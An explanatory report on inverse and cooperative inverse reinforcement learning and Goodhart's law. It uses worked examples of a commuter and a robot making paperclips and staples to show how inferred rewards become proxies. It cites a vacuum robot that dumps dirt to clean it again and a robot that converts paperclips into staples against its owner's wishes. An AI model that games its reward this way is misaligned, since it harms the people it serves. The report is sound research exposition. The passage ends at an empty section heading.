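# Inverse reinforcement learning, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning and Goodhart's law: what happens when an AI optimises values inferred from behaviour

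## What are inverse reinforcement learning and its cooperative version?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm observes what a person does and infers what the person is trying to achieve. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the AI acts as the person's partner and succeeds only if the person's goals are met, but only the person knows what those goals are. AI safety researchers care about both because they offer a way to give a machine human values without anyone having to write those values down. The worry is that both are subject to Goodhart's law, an idea from economics that a proxy for what people want tends to stop tracking it once somebody optimises the proxy strongly. The goals an AI infers from behaviour are such a proxy.

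The computer scientist Stuart Russell stated the inverse problem in 1998, and he and Andrew Ng published the first algorithms for it two years later. Economists had already been working on a closely related problem. Rawat and Rust describe in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) how econometricians who estimate preferences from sequences of choices independently arrived at much the same equations.

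### States, actions, policies and rewards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a goal and looks for behaviour that achieves it. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes an agent that interacts with an environment step by step and looks for the behaviour with the largest expected sum of rewards. Suppose the agent is a commuter who takes the train to work. Her state is everything relevant to her decision, here the station she is at and the time. Her actions are the trains she can board. A policy is a rule that tells her which train to take, or with what probability, in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each action in each state to measure how good it is. In this example, every minute of travel counts as minus one. The return is the sum of these numbers over the whole journey. In longer problems, a discount factor between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight.

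The direct train takes 50 minutes. A faster service takes 40, but she has to change, and one day in five she misses the connection and the trip takes 70. The expected return, which averages over such chances, is −50 for the direct train and −46 for the faster service, so a commuter who cares only about minutes should take the faster service. Q*(s, a) is the usual symbol for the expected return of taking action a in state s and choosing as well as possible from then on. Most of the mathematics of IRL uses these Q-values because people consider later rewards as well as immediate ones when they choose.

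Researchers in this field represent a person's values as a reward function, and the true reward is the one they assume the person has. This is a substantial assumption, since Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point to natural preference structures that no reward function can express.

### From behaviour back to rewards

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell posed the inverse problem as using measurements of an actor's behaviour over time to determine the reward function it is optimising. Russell had earlier listed the inputs more fully, in a statement that Ramachandran and Amir reproduce in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007). The inputs are the actor's behaviour in a variety of circumstances, measurements of what the actor sensed, and a model of the environment. For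 the commuter, these are a log of her mornings, what she could read on the departure board, and the timetable with its record of missed connections.

Ng and Russell assumed that the behaviour was optimal. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal, then gave three algorithms for choosing from that set. Two need the whole policy, while the third needs only a finite number of recorded trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. The set was large, a problem they called degeneracy, so they used a heuristic to pick the reward function that most clearly separates the observed policy from suboptimal ones.

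Inverse reinforcement learning is appealing because reward functions are often hard to write by hand. Chess is easy to score, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) uses driving as its example because a driver trades off many desiderata at once and could hardly say how much weight each one gets. Handwritten rewards are also prone to loopholes. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) cites a textbook example of a vacuum robot that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's best policy is to repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again.

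An AI could also copy the expert's policy directly, without inferring a reward function. Ramachandran and Amir prefer to infer the reward function because it describes the task more compactly and transfers better. If the environment changes, the AI can compute a new policy from the same reward function, whereas a copied policy covers only the old environment. Google inferred a reward function in the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of. It fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and the resulting recommendations improved global route quality by 16 to 24%.

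A result like that is evidence that the recommendations are good, but it does not establish that the 360 million parameters describe what travellers value. Skalse and Abate make this distinction explicitly. They say a false reward function is acceptable if a designer uses IRL only to imitate somebody and the imitation is good, but not if the designer wants to find out what a person wants.

### Three models of how people choose

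Suppose the AI sees the commuter board the direct train, which is slower. Perhaps she made a mistake, or perhaps she cares about something besides time, such as not having to change trains. An IRL algorithm can't infer anything from her choice without a human model, an assumption about how a person's values produce their actions. (Papers in the field usually call this a "behavioural model".) According to Skalse and Abate, most current algorithms use one of three human models.

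The simplest assumption, which Ng and Russell made, is that the person chooses optimally, taking only actions with the highest Q-value. People who forget, hurry or misjudge do not behave like this, so many later algorithms allow for noise.

Boltzmann rationality is the commonest way of allowing for it, and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats it as the standard. Better actions are exponentially more likely:

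P(a | s) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the sum in the denominator runs over all available actions a′ and makes the probabilities add up to one. The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random. As β grows, her behaviour approaches optimal choice. What counts is the difference in value, so under this model people make cheap mistakes often and expensive ones rarely.

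Maximum causal entropy changes the person's objective rather than adding noise to the final choice. At each step the person receives the reward plus a bonus α H(π(s)), where H is the Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy π spreads its probability over the actions, and α is the weight of the bonus. The resulting policy again has an exponential form, with probabilities proportional to exp(Q_soft(s, a)/α). The "soft" Q-value accounts for the person's randomness at every later step, whereas Boltzmann rationality values each action as if the person would choose optimally afterwards. In a related model, which *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists alongside Boltzmann rationality, the probability of a whole trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return.

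Skalse and Abate defend maximum causal entropy as a model of limited rationality, also using trains as an example. A traveller who knows that she may make a mistake will tend to prefer a direct connection, even if a route with several changes is slightly faster when all goes well. The model favours routes on which mistakes matter less. If α is 10 minutes, a stage of the journey at which two platforms serve equally well gains about 7 minutes in value, because the traveller can pick either at random. A stage at which the wrong platform delays her by 30 minutes gains only half a minute. But a stage with no choice gains nothing, so the model ranks a train she cannot get wrong slightly below one of the same length that she can. Skalse and Abate themselves say that the model matches human caution only roughly.

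Economists derive the same exponential formula without assuming that people make mistakes. In the models that Rawat and Rust survey, a person maximises her reward perfectly, but part of that reward comes from passing influences that she can see and the observer cannot, such as a heavy bag or a friend on the platform. If these influences follow the bell-like extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, her choices look to the observer exactly like those predicted by maximum causal entropy. The same formula therefore fits both a person who makes mistakes, which a helpful AI would correct, and a person who has reasons the AI cannot see, which it would respect.

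### What a single choice reveals

With a human model, the AI can treat each of the commuter's choices as evidence about her reward function. Suppose there are two candidates. The first counts only minutes. The second also treats each change of trains as being as bad as 10 extra minutes, so the faster service is worth −56 to her and the direct train still −50. The AI starts by giving both candidates equal probability, then sees her take the direct train once. How far those probabilities should move depends on β, which is measured per minute here.

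| β | Chance of the direct train if only minutes count | Chance of the direct train if a change costs 10 minutes | AI's belief in the dislike of changes after one direct journey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 65% | 62% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 2% | over 99% | 98% |

An AI learns almost nothing from one morning if it regards her as erratic, but is nearly certain if it regards her as reliable. If it assumes she chooses optimally, which is the limit of very large β, the direct journey rules out the minutes-only candidate, and no candidate would remain if she took the faster service the next day.

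The last column comes from Bayes' theorem. For a candidate reward R and observed data D,

P(R | D) = P(D | R) P(R) / P(D).

P(R) is the prior, the AI's belief before it observes the person's behaviour. P(D | R) is the likelihood, the probability that a person with reward R would have behaved as observed. The AI calculates it from its model of the human. Ramachandran and Amir based their version of IRL on this rule. They assumed that the person is trying to maximise reward and follows a policy that does not change over time, so the AI can multiply the likelihoods of separate choices. With β = 0.1, three direct journeys in a row therefore raise the belief from 50% to 81%.

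The designer also has to choose the prior, which affects the result. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior when nothing is known about the reward, one concentrated near zero when most states have negligible rewards, and one with peaks at the high and low ends for tasks with a few clear goals. Realistic problems have far too many candidate reward functions to list, and testing each one means solving for the best behaviour under it, so their algorithm draws samples from the posterior (the belief after the update). In tests with simulated demonstrators on random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered rewards and policies much more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

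An AI that has to act still needs something definite to optimise. Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the smallest expected loss is the best policy for the average of the candidate rewards, weighted by their posterior probabilities. After one direct journey at β = 0.1, avoiding a change is worth 6.2 minutes to her on average. The faster service saves only 4 minutes in expectation, so an AI that books her tickets should book the direct train. The inferred reward is this average reward, or any single reward function the AI uses instead.

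Developers of language models do something very similar when they train a reward model on human comparisons. Raters pick one of two answers, and the developers fit a reward function that predicts these choices through the Boltzmann formula for two options. Like IRL, this method infers rewards from choices by assuming that people choose noisily. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) lists both human feedback and IRL as ways to learn a reward function.

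### The cooperative game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough for a machine to infer people's reward function by watching them and then act on it. First, a machine that adopted the human reward function as its own would try to get coffee for itself in the morning, when it should be getting coffee for the human. This is easy to fix. The second problem is more fundamental. Classical IRL assumes that the person does the task efficiently while the machine watches, but efficient coffee-making is a poor way to teach. It doesn't allow for a person who explains the steps, shows the machine where the spare beans are and lets it try, or for a machine that asks what a button does.

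Their alternative is a game between a human and a robot. It has the following parts:

- a set of world states, a set of actions for each player, and a rule for how likely each next state is, given the current state and both actions;
- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which depends on the state s, the human's action a_H, the robot's action a_R and a parameter θ that encodes what the human cares about;
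- a prior probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor.

At the start, a state and a value of θ are drawn at random from the prior. Only the human sees θ. At every step, both players see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. For the commuter, θ could be the number of minutes of travel that she counts as equal to one change of trains. Her ticket-booking AI is scored by her true reward from the first day, even though it doesn't know that number.

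Because the human and the AI share a reward, both gain when the AI's estimate of θ improves, so nobody has to instruct the human to teach or the AI to learn. She might take the direct train on a day when the two options are almost equally good for her, just to show the AI her preference. Classical IRL is a special case of the game, in which the AI responds optimally to a human who acts as though no AI were watching. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a small example about paperclips and staples to show that such a human does not, in general, teach as well as she could. Later work used the game as a starting point for studying whether an uncertain AI would let people switch it off.

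In general games of this type, each player's policy can depend on everything that has happened, and the computing time needed to find the best pair of policies grows doubly exponentially. CIRL is easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this to turn the game into a decision problem for a single planner, with one hidden state for every combination of world state and θ. There is therefore always an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the AI's belief about θ, so the AI needs to keep only that belief from the history.

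However, the optimal pair is an ideal that the players could achieve if they agreed on their policies before the human learned θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can programme the human's policy. A real AI has to guess how the person behaves, so it needs a model of the human, as in IRL.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people put pressure on it to control something. Karwowski and colleagues illustrate this with exams. A student's results are normally a fair guide to what the student understands, but once enough depends on them, some students find ways to raise their results without understanding more, such as cheating. The exam result is then a proxy, a quantity that people optimise in place of the one that matters.

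David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later separated four ways in which a proxy can fail, and their names for them are now the usual ones:

- Regressional: the proxy is the target plus some noise, so whoever picks the highest score also picks good luck. The best of a thousand applicants on an aptitude test is probably less able than the score suggests.
- Extremal: the proxy tracks the target over the ordinary range and parts from it at the extremes. People who exercise more tend to be healthier, but twelve hours of training a day will injure most of them.
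- Causal: proxy and target move together without the proxy causing the target, so forcing the proxy changes nothing. Cooling the thermometer does not bring down the patient's fever.
- Adversarial: somebody with other aims learns what the proxy is and exploits it. When search engines ranked pages by keywords, website owners stuffed their pages with keywords.

Karwowski and colleagues expect Goodhart's law to appear in reinforcement learning as a rise and then a fall in the true reward. When an AI starts optimising an imperfect proxy reward, the true reward also rises, because most of the obvious improvements increase both. Past some point, further optimisation of the proxy lowers the true reward.

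## How does inferring values from behaviour create a proxy?

In IRL, the designer wants the AI to optimise the true reward, but the AI has only behaviour to work from, so it optimises the reward it infers. That inferred reward is a proxy even though nobody chose to use one, whereas exam results become a proxy when somebody decides to judge students by them. Error can enter at each of the four links between what the person does and what the AI does.

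1. Behaviour: the person acts, and the AI records some of it. The record may be short, or it may come from an untypical week.
2. Modelled decision: the AI treats the record as a choice among certain options, by a person who knows certain things and chooses in a certain way. The designer supplies these assumptions through the human model and the observation model, and they may be wrong.
3. Inferred reward: the AI works out which reward functions would make that decision likely, then settles on one of them or on an average. Several usually fit, so the result depends partly on the prior.
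4. Optimised action: the AI searches its own options for the one with the highest inferred reward. It may be able to do far more than the person could, which makes an earlier error more expensive.

Suppose the commuter boards the direct train because the departure board is broken and she doesn't know that the faster service is running. The log of her morning is accurate, but the AI makes an error at the second link, where it models the boarding as a choice between two trains. It infers that she dislikes changing trains and books her on direct ones for the rest of the year.

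Later links cannot restore information that an earlier one has lost. Skalse and Abate prove a version of this for ambiguity, showing that anything an algorithm computes from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as that object. More computing power at the fourth link therefore cannot recover information lost at the second or third.

Economists study a similar problem between employers and employees, where the employee has their own wishes and the employer has to find the right incentives. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the AI in their setting has no such wishes. If designers could write down the correct reward function, they could programme it in. All of the misalignment in this model comes from what the AI does not know about the human.

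### Paperclips and staples

The example that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use is small enough to follow an error along the whole chain. A human and a robot make office supplies. In the learning phase the human acts once while the robot watches, and in the deployment phase the robot acts once on its own. The reward for making p paperclips and q staples is

R = θp + (1 − θ)q,

where θ lies between 0 and 1 and only the human knows it. At θ = 0.9 a paperclip is worth 0.9 to her and a staple 0.1. She can make two items in total: two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot can make 90 of one kind or 50 of each. It begins with a uniform prior, so every value of θ is equally likely.

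She makes two staples. The robot assumes that she is an expert who takes the best available action, and two staples are best only if θ is below 0.5. The robot now believes that θ is uniform between 0 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.25.

In the deployment phase, the robot receives no more evidence. Theorem 2 of the CIRL paper extends Ramachandran and Amir's result on average rewards to show that the robot should then act as if θ were equal to its mean. The reward here is a linear function of θ, so its average over the robot's belief equals its value at the mean θ. With a mean θ of 0.25, the robot makes 90 staples, because that gives a reward of 67.5, compared with 50 for making 50 of each and 22.5 for making 90 paperclips.

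The theorem also means that the robot's uncertainty doesn't affect its actions. A robot that is certain θ is 0.25 takes the same action as one that thinks θ could be anywhere between 0 and 0.5.

If the human really is an expert, the robot loses little reward. Making fifty of each would have been better if θ is between 4/9 and 1/2, but even then the robot loses at most 5 units, and its expected loss given its belief about θ is about 0.3. The human could avoid some of this loss by choosing her two items to teach the robot, taking its reasoning into account.

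The rest of the example is this report's extension and is not in the CIRL paper. Suppose the human's true θ is 0.9, so she much prefers paperclips, but she has been making staples all week and makes two more out of habit. Her two staples are worth 0.2 to her, and two paperclips would have been worth 1.8, so she loses 1.6. The robot sees two staples, as before, draws the same conclusion and makes 90 more. These are worth 9 to her, and 90 paperclips would have been worth 81, so she loses another 72. This loss is 45 times the first because the robot makes 45 times as many items.

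Suppose the robot can also turn the 100 paperclips in the cupboard into staples. Each conversion replaces one paperclip with one staple, so it changes the reward by (1 − θ) − θ. Converting all 100 raises the inferred reward by 50 (0.5 per item) but lowers the true reward by 80 (0.8 per item).

| Robot's action | Inferred reward (θ = 0.25) | True reward (θ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Make 90 staples | 67.5 | 9 |
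| Make 50 of each | 50 | 50 |
| Make 90 paperclips | 22.5 | 81 |
| Turn 100 paperclips into staples | +50 | −80 |

Up to this point the robot has been less useful than it could have been, but 90 staples are still better than nothing. The conversion makes her worse off than if she had no robot. After both actions, the inferred reward is 117.5 and the true reward is −71. The inference is the same in both cases, but the robot gained an option whose effects on the inferred and true rewards differ in direction as well as size.

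Allowing for her mistakes improves the robot's belief but doesn't change its actions here. If the robot assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, then after seeing two staples it assigns a 28% probability to her preferring paperclips, compared with zero under the expert assumption. The mean of θ is 0.35. The robot would switch to making fifty of each only if the mean rose above 4/9, so it still makes 90 staples. It also still converts the paperclips, with an expected gain of 29. Allowing for error changes the action only if the allowance is large enough to move the mean across a threshold, or if the robot gets more evidence before it acts.

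### Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart

The robot's mistake came from a wrong model of the human and a single observation. A correct model and unlimited data would remove only part of the problem. The rest is partial identifiability, which means that several reward functions explain the same behaviour equally well, and more observations of the same kind cannot be used to tell which is correct.

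Skalse and Abate worked out exactly which reward functions these are for the three standard human models. Their reward R(s, a, s′) can depend on the current state s, the action a and the next state s′, because people often care about what happens after a choice. Three changes to a reward function matter here.

The first is potential shaping. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define

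R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 per step, the junction where the commuter changes trains has a potential of 10, and every other state has a potential of 0. She then gets 9 extra points for arriving at the junction and loses 10 when she leaves it. The loss comes one step later, so it counts for 0.9 × 10 = 9 when she decides whether to go there, and the two cancel. A person who loves arriving at the junction and hates leaving it will choose exactly the same trains as a person who doesn't care about the junction.

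Redistribution over next states leaves the average reward of each action alone and changes how that average is made up. Two reward functions R and R′ differ in this way if

E[R′(s, a, S′)] = E[R(s, a, S′)]

for every state and action, where E is the average over the possible next states S′. The commuter's −46 for the faster service is an average of −40 when she makes the connection and −70 when she misses it. Another commuter might value a trip with a successful connection at −30 and a missed one at −110. Her average is 0.8 × (−30) + 0.2 × (−110), which is also −46, so she chooses like the first commuter although a missed connection upsets her far more. Redistribution can also attach any number whatever to something that never happens in this environment, such as arriving by a ferry that does not run.

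Rescaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number:

R′(s, a, s′) = c R(s, a, s′), with c > 0.

Doubling a commuter's penalty for each minute, from minus one to minus two, doesn't change which train she likes best. Under Boltzmann rationality, she makes fewer mistakes because the differences in reward between her options also double. An AI can detect this change if β is known. If β is unknown, the AI can't distinguish her from a commuter with the original rewards and twice the β.

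Whether this ambiguity does harm depends on what the AI uses the inferred reward for. Skalse and Abate say that an application tolerates the ambiguity of a data source if reward functions that produce the same data also lead to the same result. They prove that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and rescaling. They also prove that Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a known β determines the reward function up to potential shaping and redistribution. The same holds for maximum causal entropy behaviour.

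Together, these results show that if the person really is Boltzmann-rational and the AI has enough data, the inferred reward ranks every policy correctly in the environment where the AI learned it. The AI may be quite wrong about whether the commuter minds missing a connection, but it will recommend the right train. Because the ranking is correct even among the best policies, the AI can fully optimise the inferred reward without losing true reward. This guarantee requires a correct human model, which nobody has, and it covers only that environment.

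### Why optimal behaviour reveals less

An AI can learn more about values from an imperfect demonstrator than from a perfect one. Suppose the commuter has three trains whose expected returns are −46, −50 and −90. If she always chooses optimally, she always takes the first, and the AI learns only that the first train is the best. A reward function that puts the 90-minute train above the 50-minute one fits her behaviour just as well. If she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 0.1, she sometimes takes the wrong train, but she takes the 50-minute train about 55 times as often as the 90-minute one, so the AI can infer how far apart the options are from how often she makes each mistake.

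For optimal behaviour, Skalse and Abate describe the full set of reward functions that fit. Choose any function ψ that gives each state a new value. A reward function R′ has the same optimal actions as R if

E[R′(s, a, S′) + γψ(S′)] ≤ ψ(s),

with equality for the actions that are optimal under R and for no others. The optimal actions have to reach the new value exactly, and every other action can fall short of it by any amount. This leaves far more freedom than potential shaping and redistribution do. Except in an environment with one state and two actions, there are always reward functions that agree on every optimal action and disagree about how to rank the remaining policies.

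This would not matter if the AI could always carry out the best policy. But if the best train is cancelled, for example, the AI has to choose among the others, and optimal behaviour does not show how those rank.

If two trains are equally good and the commuter always boards the same one, the AI also cannot tell whether the other is just as good or much worse. It can identify the full set of optimal actions only if she sometimes takes each of them. In the extreme case, a reward function that is zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal and so fits anything she does.

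Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw the effect in a simulation in which a robot had to learn the rewards on a two-dimensional grid. The expert demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding spot and stayed there. The robot learned where that spot was but little about the rest of the grid, which it might later have to start from or pass through.

### When the environment changes

Economists routinely infer people's preferences in one environment to predict what they would do in another. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied too little for economists to estimate the effect of a lower one from past data. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what the same people would do under other rates. In their model, lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol makes most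 citizens better off, raises more revenue and reduces carbon dioxide emissions. The calculation is useful only if the preferences inferred under the old tax still describe people under the new one.

Behaviour in one environment does not guarantee this. The two commuters both value the faster service at −46 when its connection fails on two days in ten. If the railway changes its timetable so that the connection fails on three days in ten, the expected return of the faster service falls to −49 for the commuter who counts only minutes, which is still better than −50 for the direct train. For the commuter who hates missing a connection, it falls to −54, so she should now take the direct train. An AI that watched either of them under the old timetable, for any length of time, cannot tell which of the two it is serving.

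A tiny change in the environment can expose a very large difference between reward functions that fitted the old data equally well. If the commuter's reward is −46 + k for making the connection and −46 − 4k for missing it, the average under the old timetable, with a 20% chance of missing it, is −46 for every value of k. The first commuter has k = 6 and the second has k = 16, but k = 1,000 would fit the old data just as well. If the chance of a missed connection rises to 21%, the average becomes −46 − 0.05k, which is −46.3 at k = 6 and −96 at k = 1,000.

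Skalse and Abate prove that this happens in general. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when one is in effect the negative of the other. A small distance guarantees that optimising one function instead of the other loses little reward, while a large distance means that it can lose a lot. If the new environment changes the next-state probabilities at all, even for a single state and action, then reward functions that fit the same behaviour can be the maximum distance of 1 apart, whatever that behaviour is. This holds for all three standard human models.

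A different discount factor has the same effect, as long as the person's actions make some difference to what happens next. Suppose she passes through the junction with a potential of 10. Arriving earns her 9 extra points and leaving loses her 10. At a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 9, so the two cancel. An AI that plans with 0.8 counts the loss as only 8, which leaves a gain of 1 each time she passes through. With a potential of 1,000 the gain is 100, and the AI could send her back and forth through a station she doesn't care about.

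These are worst-case results, and a reader could fairly object that no sensible algorithm would choose k = 1,000 when k = 6 fits as well. Skalse and Abate accept part of this objection. If the true reward function is probably simple, and the algorithm prefers simple ones, the inferred reward may well be close to the true one. A designer can also rule out some of the ambiguity in advance by requiring the reward to depend only on the state and the action, which makes redistribution on its own impossible.

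Such restrictions help only if the true reward satisfies them. A reward function that depends only on which train she boards would value the faster service at −46 however often the connection failed, which is wrong for anyone who cares about how long the journey takes. Some ambiguity also remains, because the designer can still combine potential shaping with redistribution by averaging the shaping term over the next states, which gives a reward that depends only on the state and the action. That average depends on the environment, so it may stop being harmless when the environment changes.

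An AI that can do things the person could not is also in a new environment, even if it works in the same office. The human in the paperclip example never had the chance to turn paperclips into staples. The robot can still work out what a conversion is worth, because the simple formula for R is based on the assumption that only the numbers of paperclips and staples matter. If the human also cared about not having her cupboard emptied, her actions with the two items would not have revealed it.

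### Inferring rewards that transfer

Two studies from 2026 try to make transfer work. They deal with different parts of the problem.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a designer who has demonstrations from one environment, such as a closed test track, and wants a policy for another, such as city streets. The data fit many reward functions, so the designer must first pick one using a normalisation, a rule that fixes the average immediate reward in each state under some chosen policy. One common version assigns a reward of zero to a particular action in every state. The choice is harmless on the test track, where all the candidate reward functions predict the same driving, but they can lead to different policies in the city. The normalisation then becomes an assumption about what the driver values, which the designer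 cannot confirm from the demonstrations.

After settling the normalisation, Hao and colleagues ask how errors in the estimated reward affect the policy for a new environment. The obvious method estimates the reward function from the demonstrations, treats the estimate as fixed, and computes the best policy for the new environment. Any error in the estimate then affects the policy roughly in proportion to its size. Their alternative solves the equations for both environments together, so the reward estimate can still adjust while the algorithm computes the new policy. They prove that this cancels the leading effect of the error, and experiments in a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory.

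Solving the equations jointly improves the connection between the third and fourth links, but only by reducing the error from finite samples. With unlimited data, both methods converge on the same reward function, which will be wrong if the normalisation is wrong or the demonstrator does not behave as the human model predicts.

The ambiguity shrinks if the AI can watch the person in more than one environment. The commuter's behaviour under the old timetable gives no information about k. When the connection fails three times in ten, a commuter with k = 6 and β = 0.1 takes the direct train on 48% of days and one with k = 16 takes it on 60%, so a few months of data would begin to distinguish them. Earlier theoretical work showed that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to determine the reward function.

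Demonstrations take effort to collect, so it matters which environments the AI requests them in. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They write the reward as a weighted sum of known features and examine, for each environment, how much the expert's behaviour would change if the weights changed slightly in a given direction. A few demonstrations are enough to estimate the reward in a direction where behaviour would change a lot, but no number will help if it would not change at all. This can happen when the change in weights amounts to potential shaping, or when it only affects rewards in situations the expert can never reach.

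The algorithm first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn, because there is not yet enough data to identify the informative ones. Once its estimate is good enough, it always requests a demonstration in the environment that would add the most new information. Villin and colleagues measure the error in whichever environment in the available set the inferred reward performs worst. They prove that after n rounds this error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, regardless of the number of environments in the set. In their experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The same rate applies to an environment outside the set, but a bias can remain that more data from the set cannot remove.

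These guarantees depend on conditions that are easier to meet in robotics than when inferring human values in general. The designer has to know in advance every feature the expert cares about and how random the expert's choices are. A wrong assumption about randomness adds an error that grows with how far the expert falls short of the model. The approach also makes sense only where the environment is easy to change. A laboratory can alter the friction of an object, and a driving simulator can make the road wet, but nobody can rerun a person's career under a different economy to see what they would have chosen. There are also no demonstrations of what people would do with powers that only the AI has.

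### Predicting people in conditions nobody has observed

A second obstacle to transfer remains even if the AI knows the reward. People act on beliefs about how the world works, and different beliefs can produce the same behaviour until conditions change. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, studied this problem for humans predicting an AI. Their results require only that the agent acts as if it maximises expected utility according to some causal model of the world, so the same reasoning applies to an AI predicting a person.

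The assumptions are generous. The observer sees the agent's situation, its decisions and the utility that results. The agent is competent, meaning that it correctly predicts the effect of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it. But the observer can't see the causal model the agent uses to make those predictions.

Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical system that chooses between treatments A and B for patients whose blood pressure also affects the outcome. They construct two causal models that agree on everything an observer could record, including how often each combination of blood pressure and outcome occurs under each treatment. They then imagine patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. For these patients, treatment A succeeds 20% of the time and B 80% in the first model, while A succeeds 80% of the time and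 B 40% in the second. The system would choose B if it had learned the first model and A if it had learned the second, but an observer couldn't tell from its past decisions which one it had learned.

How much can an observer still say? Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition under which the observer can rule out at least one decision. In the simplest case, where the outcome is either good or bad and nothing else is known about the patient, the observer can rule out decision d* if there is another decision d such that

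P_d(z, good) + P_d*(z, bad) > 1.

Here z is the new condition, P_d(z, good) is the observed probability that z holds and the outcome is good under decision d, and P_d*(z, bad) is the corresponding probability of a bad outcome under d*. The observer knows how patients fare when their blood pressure is already at the fixed level. For all other patients, the observer must allow for the worst case, in which the agent believes that fixing blood pressure at that level would make d fail and d* succeed. The observer can be sure that the agent prefers d only if the known cases outweigh all the unknown ones. In the medical example the sum is 0.6 for one treatment and 0.2 for the other, so the observer can rule out neither.

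The sum exceeds 1 only if the condition held in more than half of the observed cases, averaged over the two decisions. Past behaviour is therefore a good guide to what somebody would do in circumstances slightly different from the old ones. As the condition becomes rarer in the data, both probabilities approach zero, and the observer can no longer rule anything out.

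## Can an AI tell a person's values from a person's mistakes?

Even if the AI knew what the commuter would do in any situation, including those nobody has observed, it would still have to work out which of her actions are mistakes. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (Christiano, 2015) illustrates this with a thought experiment. An AI has unlimited computing power and a lookup table that lists what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Its task is to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano calls this the easy version of the problem because it removes shortages of data and computing power, but he thinks it is still wide open.

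The table is enough for an AI that only has to do as well as the person. But people want AI to make better decisions than they do, so it has to depart from the table somewhere. Say the commuter stops for coffee every morning and misses her train about once a week. Two AIs with the same table could treat her differently. One that regards the missed trains as a mistake will tell her to skip the coffee, while one that infers the coffee is worth the risk to her will leave her alone.

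Christiano concludes that the error model is the most important part of IRL, because it determines which parts of a person's behaviour the AI keeps and which it throws out. The usual way to improve a model is to make its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only allows the AI to imitate that person. He also doubts that human errors are any easier to describe than human behaviour as a whole. He thinks any principled answer to what the brain optimises is probably something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values. A simple error model can work in a narrow domain where people are roughly rational, such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doesn't expect it to work for designing a city or running a company.

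### Any reward fits any behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this worry into a set of theorems. They describe a person with two objects. One is a reward function R. The other is a planner p, which stands for everything that connects what the person wants with what the person does, including reasoning, habits and biases. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy:

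p(R) = π.

Boltzmann rationality is a planner in this sense, and the designer picks it in advance. Mindermann and Armstrong ask what happens if the AI has to infer the planner as well. They assume the AI knows the policy π and the environment perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching the person. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person's behaviour if together they produce π.

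Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. The commuter's mornings are therefore compatible with wanting to get to work quickly, but also with wanting to see as many pigeons as possible and being very bad at it.

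Watching the person in several environments often reduces partial identifiability, but it need not reduce this ambiguity, since the AI can explain each new piece of behaviour by adjusting the planner and keep whatever reward function it likes. The possible loss is also large. Mindermann and Armstrong borrow a result from earlier work on corrupted rewards, which says that for any policy π the AI might follow,

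max_R Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ max_{π′, R} Reg(π′, R),

where Reg is regret, the reward lost by not following the best policy for R. If the AI can't rule out any reward function, then it can't rule out one under which its policy is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

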